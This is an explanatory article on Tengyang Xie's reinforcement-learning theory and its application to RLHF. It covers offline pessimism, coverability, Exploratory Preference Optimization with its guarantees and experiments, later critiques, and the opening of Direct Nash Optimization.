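# Tengyang Xie's theoretical work on RLHF and preference optimization

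## Who is Tengyang Xie, and which ideas did Xie bring to RLHF?

Tengyang Xie is a computer scientist who works on the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Since 2024 Xie has applied that theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on judgments of its answers by people or other AI models. Reinforcement learning theorists had already spent years studying how much a learner can conclude about behaviour that rarely occurs in its data, a problem that RLHF also raises.

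Xie completed a doctorate under Nan Jiang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2023, and Jiang's curriculum vitae lists a dozen joint works with Xie. The dissertation, *Reinforcement learning with offline data* (Xie, 2023), has two parts on learning from previously collected data and a third on how this connects to learning by interaction. Xie then held a postdoctoral position at Microsoft Research's New England and New York City lab, according to UW–Madison CDIS's *CDIS Welcomes New Faculty Members*. Xie is now an assistant professor in the Department of Computer Sciences at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to the UW–Madison Data Science Institute's *Tengyang Xie* page.

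Xie's ties to Microsoft Research began before the doctorate ended and continued after the move to Wisconsin. Xie did part of the work there for a 2021 paper about pessimism. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, May 2024) proposed a way to make language models explore during training. Xie had a Wisconsin address by then, and four of the five co-authors had Microsoft addresses. Every paper in dblp's *Tengyang Xie* bibliography, as of May 2025, has co-authors.

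### How RLHF turns judgments into a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ to each possible response $y$. Preference training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically a model already fine-tuned on example answers. In the classical setup, the reference policy produces two responses to the same prompt and a judge picks the better one, giving a preference pair with a winner $y_+$ and a loser $y_-$.

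To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)}+e^{r(x,y')}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A response that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time, whether the two scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xie and others later dropped this restriction in Direct Nash Optimization.

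The aim of training is a policy with a high average score that stays fairly close to the reference policy. Formally, one maximizes

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that $\pi$ itself produces. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The number $\beta>0$ sets the strength of this penalty, and the whole device goes by the name of KL regularization.

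Early RLHF systems worked in two steps. Developers fitted a reward model, an estimate of $r$, to the preference pairs, and then ran a reinforcement learning algorithm against the estimate. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the steps by exploiting a formula for the best policy. The policy that maximizes $J_\beta$ is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

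where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the loser's score from the winner's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, and looking for the policy under which the recorded judgments are most likely, leads to the DPO loss:

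$$\sum_{(x,y_+,y_-)}-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

The DPO loss falls as the policy favours the winning response over the losing one more strongly than the reference policy did. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. In its original form, it also collects no new responses, so the result depends on what the existing pairs contain.

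### Coverage in a two-answer example

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference policy produces the better one with probability 0.001. If the reference policy generates the training pairs, about one pair in 500 will contain both answers. The rest compare an answer with itself, so they provide no information about which answer is better.

Coverage is how well data represent the responses that good policies would give. The standard measure is concentrability, the largest ratio between the probability that some policy under consideration gives a response and the probability of that response in the data. In the example, a policy that always gives the better answer has a ratio of $1/0.001$, so concentrability is 1,000. If the data contained the two answers in equal parts, no policy could have a ratio above $1/0.5=2$. Coverability is the lowest concentrability any data distribution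 could achieve. It is at most 2 here, so the concentrability of 1,000 comes from the choice of data rather than the difficulty of the problem.

The strength of the penalty also matters. If the better answer scores one point higher, the formula for $\pi^\star$ gives it a probability of about 0.3% with $\beta=1$, hardly more than before, and about 96% with $\beta=0.1$. With a weak penalty, the best policy therefore favors an answer that rarely appears among the reference policy's own responses.

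Unlike the example, real prompts allow an enormous number of responses, and coverability equals that number if every possible policy is included. Coverability is small only when the policies being considered put most of their probability on overlapping sets of responses.

### Learning from data that someone else collected

Most of Xie's early papers concern offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner uses a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give clinical trials and online education as motivating examples, because experiments on people can do harm and accurate simulators are hard to build.

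Even evaluating a single policy with another policy's data is difficult when decisions are sequential. The textbook method, importance sampling, weights each recorded sequence by the product of the two policies' probability ratios at every step. Jiang and Xie give an example with one situation and two actions, where the data come from coin flips and the policy being evaluated always takes the same action. After 20 steps, a sequence that matches this policy has a weight of $2^{20}$, more than a million, even though the problem is easy. This exponential growth with the number of steps is called the "curse of horizon". In 2019, Xie, Yifei Ma and Yu-Xiang Wang addressed it with marginalized importance sampling, which avoids the product over whole sequences by reweighting according to how often each policy reaches a situation at a given step.

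Another way around the curse is to estimate value functions. Write $s$ for the state, meaning everything relevant to the next decision, and $a$ for the action. For a language model the state is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action is the next token. The value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking $a$ in $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation

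$$Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ the average value of the actions $\pi$ takes there, and $\gamma<1$ a discount on later rewards. The learner searches a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions for one that fits this equation.

Realizability, the condition that $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function, is often not enough. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1996 that a standard iterative method can diverge with unlimited data, even when $\mathcal F$ is a one-dimensional linear class containing the true value function. Theorists therefore usually also assume completeness, which means that putting any function from $\mathcal F$ into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation gives a function that is also in $\mathcal F$. This is an odd assumption to rely on, because enlarging the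 class can break it.

Xie and Jiang studied these conditions in two papers. The first, from 2020, compared ways of approximating $Q^\star$, the value function of the optimal policy, from a fixed batch of data. The second, *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2021), avoided the completeness assumption, but only in special circumstances. Xie and co-authors soon afterwards described cases where the assumption can be avoided as rare.

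### Bellman-consistent pessimism

Pessimism and optimism are two ways for a learner to handle actions that the data hardly cover. If one answer averages a rating of 0.7 over a thousand trials and a rarer answer averages 0.9 over two, the familiar answer's value is known to within a few hundredths, while the rare answer's true value could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1. Pessimism compares the low ends of these ranges and favours the familiar answer, whereas optimism compares the high ends and favours trying the rare one. Optimism is sensible only if the trial will bring in a new rating. With fixed data it won't, and a learner that trusts the 0.9 may be exploiting an error.

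Earlier pessimistic methods commonly subtracted a penalty at every state and action in proportion to the uncertainty there. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such pointwise penalties can be too harsh and so hide good policies. They proposed to be pessimistic only once, about the total value at the starting state $s_0$:

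$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \min_{f\in\mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}} f(s_0,\pi),\qquad \mathcal F_{\pi,\varepsilon}=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathcal E(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

For each policy $\pi$ in a class $\Pi$, the algorithm keeps every candidate value function whose estimated Bellman error $\mathcal E$, a measure of how far it is from satisfying the Bellman equation on the data, is at most $\varepsilon$. It finds the lowest starting value among these functions, then picks the policy for which that value is highest. Each function kept has to fit the equation across the whole dataset, so it cannot be pessimistic everywhere at once.

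The algorithm estimates $\mathcal E$ by taking the average squared gap between $f(s,a)$ and the observed $r+\gamma f(s',\pi)$, then subtracting the smallest average squared gap that any function in $\mathcal F$ could achieve in predicting the same targets. The subtraction corrects for noise from the random next state, which varies in amount with $f$. Completeness is needed here because it guarantees that $\mathcal F$ contains the best predictor.

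The theorem assumes approximate realizability and approximate completeness, and requires no coverage condition on the dataset. It bounds the shortfall of $\hat\pi$ against any comparison policy in $\Pi$. If both assumptions hold exactly and the data cover the optimal policy $\pi^\star$ with coefficient $C$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\le O\left(\frac{V_{\max}\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

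where $J$ is expected total discounted reward, $V_{\max}$ its largest possible value, and $n$ the number of recorded transitions. Four times the data halves the error. The important point is that $C$ concerns one policy, where classical analyses had demanded coverage of every policy in the class. It is also never larger than the plain probability ratio, because it counts only those differences between distributions that affect the Bellman error of functions in $\mathcal F$. When the data miss part of what the comparison policy does, the bound gains a further term, which is small if the surviving functions agree about the missing part. And if a policy in $\Pi$ collected the data, $\hat\pi$ can be worse than it only by a statistical error that shrinks as $n$ grows.

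This is a strong guarantee about using a dataset well, but pessimism can't make up for missing data. In the two-answer example, $C$ for the better policy can be as large as 1,000, and the bound then requires 1,000 times as many samples as it would with perfect coverage.

The algorithm would also need a lot of computation because it has to evaluate each policy in turn, so Xie and colleagues added a practical version that replaces the hard limit $\varepsilon$ with a penalty and improves the policy gradually. Its guaranteed error shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$ in general, so halving it takes 32 times as much data. They ran no benchmark tests. They also corrected one result after publication. For linear value functions with $d$ features, the method needs fewer samples than the best earlier one by a factor of order $d$, but the corrected paper claims this only when the set of actions is finite and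 small. *OPRIDE* (2026), which studies learning from preferences between stretches of behaviour in a fixed dataset, uses the method as its backbone algorithm.

In 2022, Ching-An Cheng, Xie, Jiang and Alekh Agarwal made pessimism more practical with Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC). The method uses "relative pessimism", scoring a policy by its worst plausible advantage over the policy that collected the data. This addresses the worry that offline training might produce a system worse than the one already in use. The paper was runner-up for an outstanding paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

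### When the learner can collect its own data

Many applications fall between learning only from fixed data and experimenting freely. In *Policy Finetuning* (2021), Xie, Jiang and three co-authors studied one such case: how a learner can combine interaction with its environment and a reasonably good reference policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, asked something more basic. Suppose a well-covering data distribution exists, but nobody hands it to the learner or even describes it. Does its mere existence make learning by interaction easier? Their setting has $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with total reward per episode between 0 and 1. For each step $h$, let $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$. Coverability is then

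$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\inf_{\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_H}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi,\,h}\ \left\|\frac{d_h^\pi}{\mu_h}\right\|_\infty=\max_h\sum_{s,a}\ \sup_{\pi\in\Pi} d_h^\pi(s,a),$$

where $\mu_h$ is a candidate data distribution for step $h$ and the double bars denote the largest ratio over all states and actions. The equality is a lemma in the paper, and it makes the quantity easier to picture: for every state and action, take the highest probability with which any policy gets there, and add these up. In the two-answer case the sum is at most $1+1=2$, as before.

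The learner in the theorem uses GOLF, an optimistic algorithm that Jin and colleagues had published in 2021. GOLF keeps a set of value functions with small Bellman error on the data so far, much as Bellman-consistent pessimism does, but acts on the member of the set that predicts the highest reward. If the prediction is right, the learner does well, and if it is wrong, the episode produces data that help to rule it out. Assuming completeness, Xie and colleagues proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total shortfall over all episodes, known as regret, satisfies

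$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J(\pi^\star)-J(\pi^{(t)})\big)\le O\left(H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,T\,\log(TH|\mathcal F|/\delta)\,\log T}\right).$$

The average shortfall per episode therefore falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. This rate does not depend on the number of states, which matters when states are screen images or pieces of text.

The proof treats each state-action pair in two phases. During burn-in, the learner's past policies have not yet visited the pair often enough for old data to be informative about it. The threshold is $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ times the pair's probability under the ideal distribution. Because those probabilities add up to one, burn-in adds at most about $2C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ to the regret per step $h$ over the entire run. After burn-in, a function that fits the old data cannot be far wrong on new data too often. The ideal distribution appears only in the analysis, so the learner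 never has to find it.

Weaker forms of coverage do not carry over to online exploration in the same way. Pessimistic offline methods can work with data that cover only the optimal policy, but the optimal policy always generates such data, so their existence implies nothing about exploration. Xie and colleagues also considered a finer measure of coverage, based only on the Bellman errors of functions in $\mathcal F$. They constructed problems with two actions in which this measure is bounded and completeness holds, yet any online algorithm may need a number of episodes exponential in the horizon or in the measure itself, provided there are enough states. Their construction requires coverage only on average across steps, and they left open whether a stricter version would avoid this exponential dependence.

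Computation was the obstacle to training a language model this way. Before each episode, GOLF has to search a whole set of value functions for the most optimistic one, and theorists had long regarded that kind of optimism as intractable in general. It was also unclear whether realizability could replace completeness, and which other conditions from offline theory could help with exploration. One such condition is that the learner can model density ratios, which compare how often a policy and the data visit each state and action. Philip Amortila, Dylan Foster, Jiang, Ayush Sekhari and Xie brought density ratio modeling from offline to online learning in *Harnessing Density Ratios for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

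### From value functions to preference training

All of these results assume that the learner observes rewards, but Xie had also worked on a problem where it does not. In interaction-grounded learning, which Xie introduced in 2021 with John Langford, Paul Mineiro and Ida Momennejad, the learner sees only a reaction to its action and must infer from that reaction whether the action succeeded. In 2022, Xie and a larger group extended this work to reactions that also contain information about the action itself, which can mislead the learner.

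RLHF uses preference pairs in place of observed rewards, but it also involves value functions. In 2024, Xie and colleagues generalized a remark by Rafailov and others, observing that DPO implicitly minimizes a Bellman error. By fitting the policy to preferences, DPO approximates the optimal value function $Q^\star$ of a KL-regularized problem. A language model's transitions are also deterministic, since the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token. Under these conditions, optimistic exploration, which had seemed intractable, requires only one extra term in the DPO loss.

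## Why should a language model explore while it learns from feedback?

Judges can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Checking a proof or a program, for example, is usually easier than producing one. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO), Xie and colleagues argue that RLHF might therefore help a model surpass human ability, if the model kept proposing new answers and judges kept comparing them. They see the amount of feedback that existing methods need as the main obstacle, and they propose making the model deliberately try unfamiliar answers to reduce this need.

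### Passive exploration

With online feedback, judges compare responses that the current model produces during training. Online DPO, the simplest such method, repeatedly fits the policy to all the preference pairs collected so far, draws two responses to a new prompt from that policy, asks a judge which is better, and adds the pair to the data. Iterative DPO does the same in fewer rounds with large batches. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because new kinds of responses appear only through the model's own randomness.

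Their Proposition 2.1 shows how long this can take. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a problem with two possible answers in which Online DPO has a substantial chance of making no progress for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 6 rounds at $\beta=0.05$, 260 at $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. During those rounds it stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable $J_\beta$, although the two answers' scores differ by only 1/2.

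In the proof, the better answer scores 1 and the other 1/2, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability $\varepsilon=e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, which is 8% at $\beta=0.05$ and about four in a million at $\beta=0.01$. Online DPO starts from the reference policy, so most of its early pairs contain the worse answer twice. On such a pair, the two log-ratios in the DPO loss cancel, and the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. As long as every pair is like this, the reference policy fits the data as well as any other. If the algorithm keeps it, the next pair is drawn from it too, and the chance of seeing only the worse answer for $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds is about 37%.

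It is fair for the better answer in this example to become rarer as $\beta$ shrinks, because the best policy changes with $\beta$ too. With these scores, that policy favours the better answer whenever the answer's reference probability exceeds roughly $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$, which is about 1 in 22,000 at $\beta=0.05$ and far less at $\beta=0.01$. Lowering $\beta$ therefore adds to the answers that the model should find without helping it find them.

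Several groups had already suggested that offline DPO can fall behind because it lacks on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained. In a 2024 paper, Tajwar, Xie and others argued that preference fine-tuning "should leverage suboptimal, on-policy data". Proposition 2.1 shows a different problem, since learning fails there even though all the data are on-policy. Responses sampled from the model rarely include answers it is very unlikely to give, so the learner gets little information about them. In the ICLR 2025 version of the XPO paper, Xie and colleagues accordingly list the work by Tajwar and others among improvements to DPO that are "largely orthogonal to exploration".

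### How XPO works

XPO changes Online DPO in two places: where the second response comes from, and what the policy minimizes. Each round $t$ has three steps.

1. Draw a prompt $x_t$, one response $y_t$ from the current policy, and one response $\tilde y_t$ from the reference policy.
2. Ask the judge which is better, and add the pair to the data.
3. Choose as the next policy the one that minimizes

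$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)+L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss on all pairs so far and $\alpha>0$ sets the strength of the new term. After the last round, the algorithm returns whichever of its policies has the highest $J_\beta$, which one can estimate on validation data. The new term takes one line of code, and Hugging Face's *XPO Trainer* makes the method available in TRL, a software library for training language models.

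Minimizing the new term lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives, so that probability has to go elsewhere. It is less obvious why this counts as optimism. The reason lies in an identity that links a policy's probabilities to a value function. Let $f$ be a candidate value function for the KL-regularized problem. The policy that goes with it is

$$\pi_f(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(f(s,a)-V_f(s))/\beta},$$

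where $V_f(s)$ is the value that $f$ implies for state $s$. Taking logarithms and adding them up over the tokens of a response $y$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V_f(x)+\sum_h\Big(f(s_h,a_h)-\big[r(s_h,a_h)+V_f(s_{h+1})\big]\Big).$$

Each term of the sum is the Bellman error at one token. The values of the intermediate states cancel because each token leads to exactly one next state, so the identity holds only if transitions are deterministic.

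If the Bellman errors are small, rearranging gives

$$V_f(x)\approx r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_f(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The true score and reference probability of a recorded reference response $y$ are fixed, so the less probability a policy gives $y$, the higher the value it implies for the prompt. Among policies that fit the judgments about equally well, XPO therefore picks the one with the most optimistic implied value. GOLF needed a computationally demanding search to do this.

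Suppose the first pair in the two-answer problem contains the worse answer twice, with $\beta=0.05$. The proof allows only two policies, the reference policy and the optimal one, and their DPO losses are equal. But the reference policy gives the worse answer with probability 0.92 and the optimal policy with probability 0.0005, so the new term favours the optimal policy. XPO switches to that policy, which produces the better answer, and the judge can then compare the two answers. If the rare answer had been the worse one, those comparisons would have raised the DPO loss of the policy that favours it.

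### The guarantee and what it costs

Theorem 3.1 bounds XPO's error under several conditions. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with scores between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and transitions are deterministic, as they are for text. The class $\Pi$ of possible policies contains the optimal one, $\pi^\star$, which is the realizability condition. No policy in $\Pi$ departs too far from the reference policy on any response: $|\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))|\le V_{\max}/\beta$ for some number $V_{\max}$. With a suitable $\alpha$, the policy $\hat\pi$ that XPO returns after $T$ rounds then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant factor,

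$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\lesssim (V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\log^2 T}{T}}.$$

Here $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is coverability, measured over whole responses. In the two-answer problem it is at most 2 for every $\beta$. Earlier guarantees depended on concentrability under the reference policy, which can be as large as $e^{V_{\max}/\beta}$. XPO's bound contains no such term, so the required number of rounds does not grow exponentially in $1/\beta$.

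The proof starts from the fact that the optimal policy has no Bellman errors. The quantity $r-\beta\log(\pi^\star/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is then the same for every response to a prompt, and one can evaluate it on reference responses. Subtracting $J_\beta(\pi)$, and leaving out the prompt for brevity, gives

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E\big[\beta\log\pi(\tilde y)-\beta\log\pi^\star(\tilde y)\big]+\mathbb E\Big[\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-r(y)-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(\tilde y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y)}+r(\tilde y)\Big],$$

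with $y$ drawn from $\pi$ and $\tilde y$ from the reference policy. XPO's new term keeps the first average low. The second is the policy's error in estimating how much better its own response is than a reference response, and the judge sees exactly such pairs. Past pairs came from earlier policies, so the proof still has to show that a policy which fits them cannot keep being wrong about new responses. It does so with the burn-in argument from the 2022 work on coverability.

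The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ makes the required number of rounds very large. If the best response to a prompt beats the worst 99 times in 100, their scores differ by about 4.6 under the Bradley–Terry model, and the factor is at least 9,800. The required number of rounds grows with the square of the factor, which is at least about 96 million in this example. Xie and colleagues called this dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model and noted that every earlier guarantee of this kind had it too.

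Computation is also a difficulty. The theorem assumes that each round finds the exact minimum, but the new term makes the objective non-convex, so training may stop at a poor local minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the search to become harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, which is the case that motivated the method. Still, the objective is differentiable, so ordinary training software can try to minimize it, which was not true of most earlier algorithms with similar guarantees.

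### The experiment of May 2024

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of Llama-3-8B, an openly available Meta model, over three iterations, each with a large batch of pairs. Another language model judged the pairs. They compared XPO with iterative DPO, using the same prompts, judge and amount of data. AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

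| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Dong and colleagues' model, from four times as many responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |
| Meta's own chat version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.58 | 20.7 | 75.59 |

XPO leads iterative DPO by 2.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 on Arena-Hard. Xie and colleagues warn that separate training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points on both benchmarks, so these results cannot establish an advantage. After the first iteration, XPO was slightly behind on both. XPO also leads by 3 points on GSM8K, but because it lost less of its skill at mathematics, at least in this run. Between the first and third iterations, DPO fell from 77.79 to 72.93 and XPO from 76.57 to 75.97.

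The experiment also departed from the theory. Both responses in a pair came from the current model, although Xie and colleagues had warned that this can make exploration fail when $\beta$ is small. They set $\beta=0.1$, above the range of Proposition 2.1. They also reduced $\alpha$ to zero for the third iteration, so exploration could affect the final model only through data from earlier policies. These are reasonable engineering choices, but they mean the experiment did not test the case where the theory predicts a large benefit.

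The ICLR version contains no experiments, and Xie and colleagues describe its focus as "purely theoretical". They added a guarantee for large batches and wrote out a variant that draws the second response from a random mixture of all policies so far.

### Removing the exponential factor

Within days of XPO, Cen and colleagues proposed a similar bonus in a method called VPO, and Zhang and colleagues proposed another in SELM. Later work has mostly treated the three together. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced the exponential factor to the choice of response that new responses are compared against. If a reference response scores 0, a response that scores 6 beats it 99.75% of the time, and one that scores 8 beats it 99.97% of the time. Telling those two apart by comparing each with the reference takes a large number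 of comparisons, but when they are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the opponent at intervals with the policy it has just trained. Even a weak opponent lets the learner improve by a fixed amount, so about $R_{\max}$ replacements suffice. The bonus also changes to favour policies with a high estimated chance of beating the opponent instead of a high estimated score. The number of samples then grows with $R_{\max}^7$. That is still steep, but at a score range of 4.6 this factor is about 44,000, compared with 96 million for the exponential factor. Xie and colleagues had therefore underestimated what an algorithm can do under the Bradley–Terry model. The main theorem assumes that preferences are linear in known features, and an appendix extends it to more general models.

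In a three-iteration test on Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO scored 36.10 on AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 38.23 and SE-POPO scored 40.12. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, XPO scored 8.21, slightly below DPO's 8.28. XPO's answers were also about 4% longer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the bonus, because lowering the probability of recorded responses encourages longer ones. They separately used iterative DPO to compare two sources for the second response in each pair. After three iterations, the model beat its starting point 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the initial model.

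This makes it hard to choose which responses to compare. XPO's theory compares the current policy's responses with the reference policy's, because two responses from the current policy may explore badly. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) makes a related criticism of VPO, whose bonus rewards uncertainty relative to a fixed policy while its comparisons reduce only the uncertainty between two responses from the current policy. But comparisons with a fixed policy become less informative as the model improves, so replacing that policy occasionally, as SE-POPO does, is a sensible compromise.

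### Do such bonuses lead to exploration?

Li, Oh and Li (2025), from Xie's own department, raised a more fundamental objection in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. They examined the general approach behind these methods, which is to fit a reward model to the judgments and add a bonus for reward models under which the best policy would achieve a high $J_\beta$. They proved that with KL regularization this bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged. Intuitively, raising every score for a prompt by the same amount increases the bonus without changing any predicted preference. With several other measures of distance from the reference policy, the bonus is harmful because it favours responses that the reference policy already gives often.

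The objection applies to the recipe, not to XPO's actual loss. That loss has a term that lowers the log-probability of particular reference responses, and adding a constant to every score does not change that. Li and colleagues count this term as a valid special case of their framework, in which a bonus must push harder on responses that are rarer under the reference policy. Their result therefore does not undermine Theorem 3.1, which concerns the same term.

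Their measurements are less favorable to XPO. They trained two models for three iterations and counted how often each beat its starting point on held-out prompts. With Mistral-Instruct, XPO won 79.7% of the time and DPO 78.4%. With Llama-3-8B, XPO won 72.4% and DPO 73.1%. Their own bonuses reached at best 81.0% with Mistral and 75.0% with Llama. These results and the earlier tests suggest that XPO's bonus adds a point or two at most on ordinary chat prompts, and sometimes nothing.

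Ordinary chat prompts may be a poor test, though, since the theory predicts a benefit only where good answers are rare. Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to that situation. They took 17,000 mathematics problems, removed those that the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, and trained on the remaining 12,000. They then gave the trained models 16 attempts at each problem in three benchmarks. On average, models trained with DPO solved 56.9% of the problems at least once, and those trained with the exploration bonuses solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. This is the best evidence so far that deliberate exploration helps where Xie and colleagues said it should, although the comparison did not include XPO.

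XPO has since become a standard baseline. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), for example, compares against it, again with three iterations on Llama-3-8B. Other methods estimate uncertainty directly. One method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains a model of uncertainty about the reward and uses it to choose which responses to compare.

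Some theorists doubt that optimism is necessary. Di Wu and three co-authors proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) that a learner can follow its current best estimates instead. With KL regularization, its total shortfall grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, the same order that earlier work had achieved with optimism. In their experiments, this simple approach did about as well as more elaborate ones. The growth rate alone does not settle whether a weakly regularized model would find its rare good answers in time, because that also depends on how the number of rounds changes with $\beta$, which Proposition 2.1 describes.

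## Should preferences be modelled as one score, pairwise contests or several ratings?

XPO's guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a single score. Xie worked on two other methods in the same year. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) learns from contests between pairs of responses without assuming that the preferences come from an underlying score. ArmoRM, a reward model, predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, then combines them into one score.

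### Preferences that form a cycle

Suppose a judge cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of them. Answer A is the most accurate, second on brevity and last on clarity. B is the clearest, second on accuracy and last on brevity. C is the shortest, second on clarity and last on accuracy. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single score would have to satisfy $r(A)>r(B)>r(C)>r(A)$, which is impossible. The Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, even though the judge always chooses the same answer from each pair.

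Since no answer in the cycle is best, training needs another goal. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, build on earlier work by Munos and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues that treats the problem as a game. Two policies answer the same prompt, and the one whose answer the judge prefers wins. Write $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ for the chance that $\pi$ wins. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. The rules are the same for both players, so both can use a single policy $\pi^\star$, which satisfies

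$$P(\pi^\star\succ\pi)\ge \tfrac12\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

In the cycle, $\pi^\star$ gives each answer one third of the time. Every other policy has an opponent that beats it more often than not. A policy that always gives A, for example, loses every contest to one that always gives C.

### How DNO approaches the equilibrium

DNO works in iterations. In iteration $t$, the reward of a response is its expected win rate against the current policy $\pi_t$, and the next policy should give more probability to responses with high rewards:

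$$r_t(x,y)=\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big],\qquad \pi^\star_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}}{Z_t(x)}.$$

The second formula has the same form as the one for the best KL-regularized policy, except that the current policy replaces the reference policy and $\eta$ replaces $\beta$. A larger $\eta$ changes the policy less.

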